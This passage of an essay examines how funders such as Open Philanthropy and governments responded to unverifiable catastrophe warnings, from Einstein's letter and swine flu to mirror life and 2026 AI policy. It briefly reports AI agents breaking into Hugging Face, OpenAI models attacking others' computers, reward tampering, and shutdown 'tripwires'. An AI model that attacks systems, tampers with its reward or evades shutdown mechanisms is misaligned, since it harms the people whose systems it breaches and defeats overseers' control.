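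In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues seemed uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious, but seemed to have no particular reason to dismiss it. When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem, and none of the book's critics used the argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced Karnofsky that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

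Suppose, for illustration, that a donor thinks a warning has a 10% chance of being true. If experts who had studied it would stay silent in 30% of the cases where it was true and 90% of those where it was false, their silence should lower the donor's estimate to about 3.6%. If the experts have never studied it, they will be silent either way, so the estimate should stay at 10%.

Most of what Karnofsky learned removed a reason for doubt, but it was much weaker as direct evidence that AI would be dangerous. He also judged for himself that the book's critics were unconvincing, a kind of judgment he had felt unqualified to make in 2007. He did have some technical evidence, since reinforcement learning was advancing and seemed to make agents easier to build than tools.

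Karnofsky had also become less insistent on feedback, meaning the chance to try something, see the result and adjust. A review of 100 claimed philanthropic successes, and his reading about Jeremy Bentham and early scientists, persuaded him that people had sometimes been right through reasoning alone. Collections of successes have the same selection problem as Clarke's collection of ignored warnings. Karnofsky answered that a handful of the largest foundations had produced many of the successes, so these were unlikely to be a few lucky results from a huge number of attempts. That argument hardly applies to Bentham and the early scientists.

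He doubted that he had been stubborn or illogical, though he knew no good way to assess this, and he thought his new views might be as flawed as the old ones. He decided to investigate strange but important-sounding arguments sooner, but still to refuse to bet on any he hadn't investigated.

### The case for a bet

In 2016, Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for funding work on those risks. He estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. Hubinger's 10% estimate is for a different event. Karnofsky expected the consequences of transformative AI to be mostly good, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely. He still thought the work was justified because the stakes were high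 and there were few other funders.

His greatest doubt had been whether anyone could do something useful so early. He now saw problems that researchers could start on, such as preventing a system from tampering with the signal that rewards it. Even if that work failed, it would train people who might be needed later. He also warned that funders could do harm. People paid to study the misuse of AI would have a reason to attract attention to it, which might lead to premature regulation.

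Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers for their views and had spoken to 25 by the time Karnofsky wrote. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but several prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk. Most of those who did talk had given the subject little thought. Their mild support was therefore weak evidence, and Karnofsky says it changed his view only slightly.

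### How the funder checked its own beliefs

Open Philanthropy set up a team to examine the beliefs its priorities depended on. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls the team's subject being summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". His own report for this project multiplied the probabilities of six premises to put the risk from AI at about 5%. Open Philanthropy then sought outside reviews, and the reviewers' estimates of that risk ran from less than one in a million to more than 75%. Such reviews can expose a weak premise and show where people disagree, but they can't establish which reviewer is right, and the funder chooses whom to ask.

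A prize lets strangers criticise the funder as well. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried financed, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its estimates about AI. The fund put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if human-level AI arrived by 2070, and offered the top prize for moving that figure below 3% or above 75%. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November, before the fund chose any winners. Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest in 2023 and gave prizes to several essays that argued for less worry about AI.

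Prizes reach people the funder has never met and reward them for disagreeing. But the judges are the people whose beliefs are in question, so an essay that exposes their blind spot may lose for that reason. Paying the most for the essay that most changes the judges' beliefs also attracts extreme arguments, and the most persuasive of many essays may be the one whose mistake is hardest to find.

A donor can limit the damage from a mistaken worldview by dividing the budget between worldviews, which are sets of beliefs about what matters and what evidence to trust. Suppose a donor gives 10% credence to a worldview on which $1 million of AI safety work does 1,000 units of good, and 90% to one on which it does none. The same money spent on bed nets does 10 units on either worldview. The AI work has an expected value of 100 units, so a donor who maximises expected value would spend the whole budget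 on it, while one who divides the budget by credence would spend 10% on it, even if the estimate rose from 1,000 units to a billion.

Dividing the budget between worldviews keeps a donor from committing all of it on the strength of one argument just because the claimed stakes are larger. It can also suit an ambiguity-averse donor, like the one who split money between two Alzheimer's programmes. But it doesn't correct a mistaken credence, and it wastes most of the money if the neglected worldview is right.

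Open Philanthropy accepted that many grants would fail, an approach it calls hits-based giving. If each of 20 grants has an independent 5% chance of a great success, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. This protects a funder against bad luck with particular projects, but not against a false premise shared by all 20, which would make them all fail. The funder also has to be able to recognise a success, which is much harder when a grant addresses a danger that has not yet arrived than when it funds a vaccine.

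### Funders who chose differently

Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Skype, supported the Institute when Karnofsky would not. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn hoped that researchers would develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut down an AI if it starts to behave abnormally. He conceded that nobody could say so far in advance exactly what such tools were worth. Karnofsky answered that this uncertainty was his objection. They disagreed about whether a donor should pay before anyone could measure the benefit.

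Tallinn now gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Several recommenders each estimate how much good further money would do at each applicant, and a program combines their estimates. The process favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. An unusual project can therefore get funded with a single advocate, but the fund will sometimes pay for a project only because one person overrated it. Using several recommenders also doesn't protect the fund from a mistaken belief they all share.

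The Long-Term Future Fund spread its money over many small grants. EA Funds reports that the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 on average. The fund is now closing, and a new fund for transformative AI will support much of the same work.

GiveWell held back because it preferred strong evidence of substantial good to weak evidence of far more good. A donor can share that preference without thinking the danger is imaginary. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* defends a related instinct, that people should be slower to act on a probability when they are unsure of the reasoning behind it, even if the probability is the same.

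Other foundations fund work on AI but have different priorities. The *Open Call for Proposals* from Humanity AI, a group led by ten philanthropies, offers $10 million for American projects on education, work and culture. The group wants the people AI already affects to have more say in how companies and governments use it. This explains the group's own choice, and the group does not explicitly reject work on extinction, though money spent on these projects can't also fund that work.

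### Where the money goes now

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed more than $1 billion in 2025. It made more than 200 grants for technical research on AI safety, totaling $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that he initially doubted AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He changed his mind as AI kept progressing faster than he expected, though he notes that extrapolating from recent growth is also how bubbles form.

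Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). It also raised its commitment to GiveWell's global health recommendations for that year from $175 million to $1 billion. If both figures hold, about half of the year's money will go to charities of the kind Karnofsky preferred in 2011. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) calls the increase in global health and wellbeing funding a temporary surge, partly meant to prepare organisations for the billions that new donors may soon give. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start ambitious AI safety projects on problems "that no one owns".

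Berger told Smith that the early interest in AI rested on "a low probability, but a really big outcome". That resembles the argument Karnofsky rejected in 2012. The 2016 case was a speculative bet, but it was far from a Pascal's mugging because it started from a probability of at least 10% and named work people could do.

### One circle of funders and experts

Critics say that funders like these pay for the experts who then confirm their views. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Coxon's resignation as part of an organised campaign by effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways to do good, though Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for news coverage of AI. A worried researcher,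 a worried forecaster and a worried journalist may therefore all have the same funder.

The people involved are closely connected. Amodei worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's argument in 2011, and Karnofsky later married Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and joined the company. Carlsmith joined Anthropic too. Cotra moved from Coefficient to METR, which now inspects Anthropic. Berger discloses that his wife works for MATS, a training programme that Coefficient funds.

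In 2016 Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations, but didn't consider it decisive. In Smith's interview, Berger responds to this concern by saying that many of his staff come from outside effective altruism and that no community has a monopoly on doing good. But a vaccine developer on the staff is little help in judging a forecast about superintelligence. For years almost nobody else would pay for this research, so nearly everyone who did it was bound to have the same few funders. That is the better defence, but it doesn't make the researchers independent.

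The funders' wealth may influence them in the opposite direction. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of AI safety money depends on the stock-market listings of AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna is Coefficient's main donor, also have much of their wealth tied to AI.

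A slowdown could therefore shrink the budgets of the people who advocate it. Such donors have little financial reason to exaggerate the danger, but they may prefer remedies that leave the companies valuable. Berger denies that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation" and says it has less personal stake in the companies' rivalry. Giving the profits away doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that some of the profits will buy bed nets, so even a malaria charity gains if those investments succeed.

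### Knowing whether the money worked

Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute, that it had too little feedback, is the hardest to answer. Coefficient says in its letter that its global health grants have saved more than 100,000 lives. For AI safety, it reports that its money helped start a field whose members have done important work. MATS, for example, began with five fellows after a $250,000 grant in 2019. It now trains around 100 scholars at a time, and says that more than 80% of its former students work full-time in AI safety and security. Those figures show that the programme supplies people to the field, but not whether those people have made a catastrophe less likely.

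Berger thinks the early bets have "aged really well". When AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyse the attack. Coefficient had helped Redwood get started and had given it $36 million in November 2025. This is evidence that Coefficient foresaw a need and paid for people who could meet it, although the investigation came after the break-in. In 2012, Karnofsky advised the Institute to produce something whose value outsiders could recognise without accepting its theory. The same advice would suit Coefficient's grantees, and a safety method that companies adopt because it works better would meet that standard.

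## How governments and courts handled earlier warnings

Officials and judges, like donors, have had to respond to frightening claims they couldn't check, and did so long before anyone warned them about superintelligence. The five claims below concerned an atomic bomb, an influenza epidemic, a particle collider, asteroids and a new kind of microbe.

### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He was little known and expected officials to ignore him, so he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign his warning (*How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*). Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, wrote that recent work by Szilard and Enrico Fermi might soon make uranium an important source of energy. He added that a chain reaction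 in uranium might also lead to a bomb that could destroy a whole port, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

Physicists could test whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible, though nobody had yet done the experiment. Officials had no good way to find out how far the Germans had got toward an atomic bomb. According to OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, President Roosevelt approved research because he thought the country could not risk Hitler alone having such bombs.

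That approval committed him to very little. A committee first met on October 21, and its first budget was $6,000. Five days later Szilard sent the committee's chairman a memo. *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939) proposed a pile of about 100 metric tons of graphite with 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide inside it. Szilard admitted that nobody could yet predict with any confidence whether it would work. The pile that worked, in Chicago in December 1942, contained more than three times as much graphite.

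The US government spent more as the evidence grew stronger. According to the Library of Congress (2020), the committee recommended in November 1939 that the government buy uranium oxide and pay for more experiments, and information from Britain in 1940 made a weapon look more feasible. The Spokesman-Review dates Roosevelt's approval of a plan to build the bomb to October 9, 1941. The Manhattan Project followed in 1942 and cost about $2 billion. Increasing the spending gradually was sensible for testing whether a bomb was feasible, but it was risky because experiments couldn't show how much progress Germany had made. If Germany had been as far ahead as Szilard feared, two years of small steps might have been too slow.

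Szilard was right about the physics, but he overestimated the German programme, which "never came remotely close" to a bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. Allied investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The project continued, and in August American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By then Szilard was more afraid of the American bomb and had organised a petition among the project's scientists. Officials had reviewed the evidence before each increase in spending, but nobody had made the project depend on the German threat that first justified it.

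### The swine flu programme of 1976

Early in 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill. Harvey Fineberg, a public health expert, told WNYC Studios that one of them left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Laboratories identified a swine flu virus of the type then blamed for the 1918–19 pandemic, and blood tests suggested several hundred soldiers had caught it. No test could show whether the virus would return in the autumn.

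In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers, so in August Congress passed a law requiring injured people to sue the government instead of the makers. Vaccination began in October. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reports that more than 40 million people had the injection. The disease never reappeared. Officials halted the programme in December, after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. Later studies put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in all.

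Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in January 1977, asked Fineberg and the political scientist Richard Neustadt to find out what had gone wrong. Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that officials had decided more in March than they needed to. Manufacturers had to start making the vaccine then to have it ready by autumn, but officials could have waited to decide whether to inject it until they knew if the virus was spreading anywhere else. Instead they treated both as one decision and never said what would make them stop. Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, had asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate people and store the vaccine instead, but he got no definite answer.

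The book's closing chapter, *Reflections*, begins with a recommendation from the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office said that when officials have very little scientific data, they should set points at which to formally reconsider a programme. Neustadt and Fineberg add that reviewers need a record of what officials assumed at the start, because without it they can't tell which assumptions have since failed.

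The other advisers' worry about slow distribution was reasonable, but its force depends on a probability that the officials never stated publicly. Suppose that an epidemic would cause a loss of 2,000, that making the vaccine costs 10, and that injecting everyone costs another 30, including side effects. Early injections would prevent 60% of the loss, and injections after an outbreak only 40%. The expected losses are then:

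| | If the chance of an epidemic is 5% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 100 | 200 |
| **Make the vaccine and store it** | 71.5 | 133 |
| **Make it and inject everyone** | 80 | 120 |

Storing the vaccine is better if the probability of an epidemic is below about 7%, and injecting everyone is better if it is above that. By October, nobody had found the virus elsewhere. Suppose it would have turned up by then in 80% of cases where an epidemic was coming and 10% of cases where one wasn't. Not finding it should then have lowered a credence of 10% to about 2.4%, which is below the threshold. So even someone who rightly supported mass vaccination in March could have changed their mind before the first injection.

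### Asking courts to stop the collider

The physicists' arguments over whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole also reached the courts. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the project. The judge dismissed the case that September because the American share of the project was too small for the environmental law they relied on to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights had already declined to order a halt.

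None of these courts decided whether the safety argument was sound. Germany's Constitutional Court came closest when it rejected a complaint in 2010. It held that claimants must show at least a conceivable connection between the experiment and the disaster, even when the alleged harm is as large as the destruction of the Earth. This requirement is a good answer to a Pascal's mugger, who has only the size of the harm to offer, but it doesn't help much when critics describe a mechanism and experts disagree about it.

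The law professor Eric Johnson explains in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) why a judge might prefer to avoid the question. An American court considering a temporary halt compares the hardship to each side. A halt would leave thousands of workers at CERN idle, while the feared harm from continuing is the loss of the Earth and everyone on it. Johnson observes that a harm this large "tends to swamp even tremendous probability discounting", so a judge who applied the test literally would have to stop almost any experiment that somebody claimed could end the world. The hearing might also take place only ten days after the lawsuit began, leaving the judge little time to learn particle physics.

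Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, proposes that judges examine the institution making the safety claim, including its culture, its internal politics, and whether the people who assessed the risk had careers at stake. They would also ask how complicated the safety argument is, because a long argument has more places where bias can affect a judgment. Judges could also compare what experts say about their own experiment with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, called the danger from the collider negligible, but when writing about finance, she said that experts overlook unlikely events and have conflicts of interest.

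CERN does badly on several of these questions. All five members of its safety group came from its own theory division. Its chief scientific officer said that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero, rather than very small. The reasons for confidence also kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider could make a black hole in the foreseeable future, but in 2001 two teams showed that CERN's might. CERN responded in a 2003 report that black holes would evaporate. After a leading theorist questioned that in 2004, CERN commissioned the work that led to Giddings and Mangano's paper.

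Johnson points out that the CERN theorist John Ellis called the collider's safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". A conclusion looks suspicious if it stays the same whenever the reasons for it change. But Ellis explained that the reply to each new worry was the same argument from cosmic rays, and people who already have one strong argument can lose several weaker ones without having a reason to change their minds. Johnson himself says that none of this makes the collider dangerous.

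His questions would raise doubts about nearly any advanced laboratory, since the people who understand its work usually have ties to it. They give a judge good grounds to demand a review by outsiders, but not to assume that the critics are right. Their advantage is that a judge can answer them by finding out who wrote a safety report and who they work for, whether the report is about black holes or an AI model.

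Officials took no precautions as a result of the lawsuits. The collider began regular operation, and in 2012 physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson.

### Counting asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. Ten years later Congress asked NASA how astronomers could find asteroids that might hit the Earth. The idea still seemed absurd to many people, but it became harder to dismiss in July 1994, when astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter.

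With asteroids, officials had two advantages they lacked in the other cases. Craters on the Earth and the Moon gave them a rough rate of impacts, and astronomers can calculate each asteroid's orbit decades ahead. In 1998 NASA agreed with Congress to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. Astronomers met the target a little late, by about 2011.

The survey reduced the estimated risk without deflecting any asteroids. Suppose an asteroid of that size hits the Earth once every 500,000 years on average, so that the chance in any century is 1 in 5,000. If astronomers find 95% of them and show that none will hit in the next hundred years, only the 5% they haven't found could hit in that time, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. Anyone with a good telescope can check part of that result.

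In 2005 Congress set a harder target: to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA missed it by a long way, and because the target was a number, everybody could see that. By the end of 2025 astronomers had found more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, but fewer than half of the estimated 25,000 that are at least 140 metres wide. One reason was a lack of money. NASA spent only about $4 million on the search in 2009, though the figure had reached $40 million by 2014.

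The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth can rise before it falls. In February 2025 the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit in 2032 reached about 3%, and within days new observations had cut it to almost zero. Astronomers expected this pattern, because each observation narrows the range of possible paths, and the Earth stays inside that range until close to the end. Because NASA routinely publishes these estimates, people could follow the rise and fall without having to decide whom to trust.

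NASA also tested a remedy in September 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into a small, harmless asteroid. The crash shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. This is now the only case here with evidence about both the danger and a way to prevent it.

### The warning about mirror life

Most of the molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA of right-handed ones. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, in which all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Immune systems might fail to recognise one, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it. If it escaped from a laboratory, it might spread through people, animals, plants and soil with little to stop it.

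Governments first paid scientists to work towards making a mirror cell. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to build "synthetic mirror cells". *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a workshop that year with no immunologists present. The biologist John Glass recalls that everybody there thought the idea was cool.

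Open Philanthropy had begun paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological dangers, including mirror cells. In 2022 Esvelt took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't find one, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he asked. A larger group then invited experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, became convinced the danger was real. So did Glass, who said that two decades of his own work could be helping to make a catastrophe possible.

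In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) quotes their conclusion that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers".

This is unusually good testimony, because several of the scientists were arguing against research they had hoped to do, and they asked people from other fields to prove them wrong. It isn't fully independent, since Open Philanthropy helped pay for the investigation and for the nonprofit that continues it. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a June 2026 debate where participants discussed how public agencies had funded the science, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk had funded much of the work warning about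 it. The funding may explain who looked for the danger, but not why a biologist would oppose her own project.

The technical report is also openly speculative. The words "may" and "possible" appear in it hundreds of times, according to McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms, told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would compete badly and wouldn't survive well (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Other sceptics point out that the immune system already recognises some sugars in both mirror-image forms.

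Officials can check how close anyone is to making a mirror bacterium. Laboratories have built mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, but nobody has yet built a mirror ribosome, which a cell needs to assemble proteins. WHO thinks mirror life is at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Researchers can also test how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules. But the only way to fully test how a mirror bacterium would behave is to make one, which the scientists want to prevent.

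The first official responses imposed few burdens. UNESCO recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for clear red lines and suggested a global forum to agree on them. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms, but acknowledged that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would need further legislation. In September the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research.

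The American ban on funding mirror organisms is in one footnote of a much broader policy on dangerous pathogens. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 will remain suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The government has therefore tied a restriction that few scientists oppose to others that many oppose, as officials tied two decisions together in 1976. If Congress or a later president scraps the policy because of its effect on tuberculosis research, the ban could end too.

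Scientists disagree mainly about how close research should be allowed to come to making a mirror bacterium. Adamala would stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, because she thinks the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to build one to manufacture drugs, and thinks it would still be far from a living cell. WHO says that chemical methods could supply enough mirror molecules for medicine. If that is right, stopping before the ribosome would sacrifice little, though still more than giving up only the bacterium. A voluntary code, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests as a start, might be enough while the work is this difficult. It would protect much less once a single laboratory could do the work.

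### The first step and what followed

| Case | First official step | Could officials undo it? | How evidence grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | A committee and $6,000 | Yes | Experiments supported the physics, and the German threat faded |
| Swine flu | $135 million and a promise to vaccinate everyone | Only until the injections began | The virus failed to reappear |
| Collider | None | Not applicable | Physicists improved the safety argument |
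| Asteroids | A study, then a sky survey | Yes | Each new orbit narrowed the risk |
| Mirror life | Advice, and a ban on federal funding | Yes | Slowly, from components and expert criticism |

The cheap first steps were also the easiest to reverse, and in the uranium and asteroid cases they paid for the evidence that officials needed next. A ban on funding mirror life is also cheap and reversible, but it doesn't produce such evidence. It is meant to keep mirror life from being created while people study its components.

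Evidence also has to arrive while the decision can still be changed. In 1976 it accumulated quickly, since every week without a new outbreak was informative, but officials had already decided. Delaying the collider would have been expensive but reversible. If the critics had been right, switching it on would have been irreversible, and any evidence from running it would have come too late to use.

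### Why the cases don't give a rate

How many of the five warnings were true depends on the standard used. None was true if the catastrophe must have happened, but at least two were if the danger only has to be physically possible. Einstein's letter was right that an atomic bomb could be built, although it was wrong about Germany. Asteroids are a real danger even though no large one has struck since the warnings began. The warning about mirror life is still undecided.

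Historians also remember these cases for how they turned out, whether or not they were typical. The letter is famous because the bomb worked, and the swine flu programme because the epidemic never came. Like the review of supposed false alarms, a list of famous cases leaves out most of the warnings that officials received. It also can't include a case that ended in human extinction, the same problem Tegmark and Bostrom noticed in the collider argument.

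Even a random sample of five warnings would be too small to show how often warnings come true. If one of the five came true, the usual 95% confidence interval for the real rate would run from about 0.5% to 72%. To estimate the rate properly, someone would have to record every serious warning when it was made, with a date and a test for whether it came true, then wait for the outcomes.

If every laboratory follows the scientists' advice and nobody makes a mirror bacterium, people in 2100 will see no catastrophe, and they won't know whether the warning was true.

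## How governments have handled warnings about AI

Governments began responding to warnings of an AI catastrophe in 2023. They differ mainly in how much evidence they want and who has to supply it. Some expect the people giving the warning to prove it, while others pay for tests themselves or make the developers produce the evidence.

| Response | Mistake it mainly guards against | Evidence that should change it |
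|---|---|---|
| **Dismissing the warning** | Obeying a false one | Signs that whoever wins the race would lose control too |
| **Waiting for better evidence** | Passing a badly aimed law | Studies of which systems are dangerous |
| **Paying for tests** | Either mistake, if someone acts on the results | The results |
| **Requiring disclosure** | Missing a danger that companies already know about | Alarming reports, or signs that companies leave things out |
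| **Requiring approval, or a ban** | Ignoring a true warning | A reliable way to show that a system is safe |
| **Agreeing on international principles** | Slowing down alone while a rival carries on | Whether rivals sign and comply |

What officials say about a warning can be a poor guide to what their government does about it, as happened in Washington.

### President Trump's dismissal

Two days after Coxon resigned, reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns that AI might lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump was worried about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind. That Sunday he blamed "negative forces" for warning of things that he said wouldn't happen, but he didn't explain who he meant, according to MPR News.

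Trump's reason concerns what would be lost by slowing down, not whether a superintelligence would obey the country that built it. If it wouldn't, winning the race wouldn't protect that country. His own figure of a year's lead also leaves room for some caution, because a lead that long would survive a six-month slowdown even if China continued at full speed.

No evidence can change a credence of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Trump's credence is probably slightly above zero, since he also said that "we can put guardrails". But if he started at one in a million, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise his credence to only about 0.1%.

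His adviser David Sacks told the companies that they didn't need anyone's permission to slow down, and that their motives weren't purely altruistic because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent such an attack, but it adds no reason to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

### What the White House did

The Trump administration had been arranging checks on AI models for months. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In June Trump signed an order that lets officials spend up to a month before release examining the most advanced systems for national security risks. Newsday (2026) notes that companies can decline to take part. JURIST's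 *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review.

Outsiders can't tell how demanding the government's examination is, so they can't judge what it means when a model passes. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the details would go only to a select group of companies. Officials may have good reasons to hide a test for weapons knowledge from people who want such weapons.

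On September 29 six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. It includes outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". In October a federal task force began work and told the companies to report incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by January 31. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

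A president with no concerns about extinction has overseen a fair amount of new inspection. The two can be consistent, because the same checks also help against cyberattacks, which is reason enough to have them. Campaigners who want binding rules reply that a company can abandon a promise when it becomes inconvenient. Self-regulation also depends on executives listening to their own staff. On the day of the accord, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety concerns from inside the company, months before its models attacked other people's computers.

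### Newsom's veto

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill was meant to prevent mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more, and the state could have sued developers who broke the rules.

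Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it wasn't based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He was asking for evidence about which systems to regulate, a more modest demand than proof that AI could kill everyone.

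The objection has some merit, since a threshold based on cost will miss a cheap model that is good at designing viruses. But a regulator can apply such a threshold before training begins, whereas it can apply a rule based on a model's abilities only after someone has built and tested the model. The largest models are also the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before.

Wiener said the veto left the companies without any binding restrictions. Meta, OpenAI and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had opposed the bill, partly because they feared it would hold back research and drive developers away. Newsom then asked Li and two other experts to study the question, which gave his delay some purpose, but the companies had released another generation of models by the time the experts reported.

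### Britain's institute

Britain set up a permanent body to collect evidence. In April 2023 the government set aside an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. A month later, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the autumn Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said people didn't need to lose sleep over the most extreme risks, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models and studies ways to make them safer. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 and focused it more on crime and national security. Some researchers objected that it would no longer work on bias.

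On November 29, 2026, its leaders wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also found no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. In a passage Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, they added that it was "highly uncertain" how far AI would go in building its own successors (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

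This is better testimony than a company's because the institute tests models but doesn't sell them. It supports what Hubinger said in September about the lack of a plan for alignment. However, a lack of evidence that safety methods will work isn't evidence that they will fail. Some of the institute's evidence, such as Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development work, also came from the companies.

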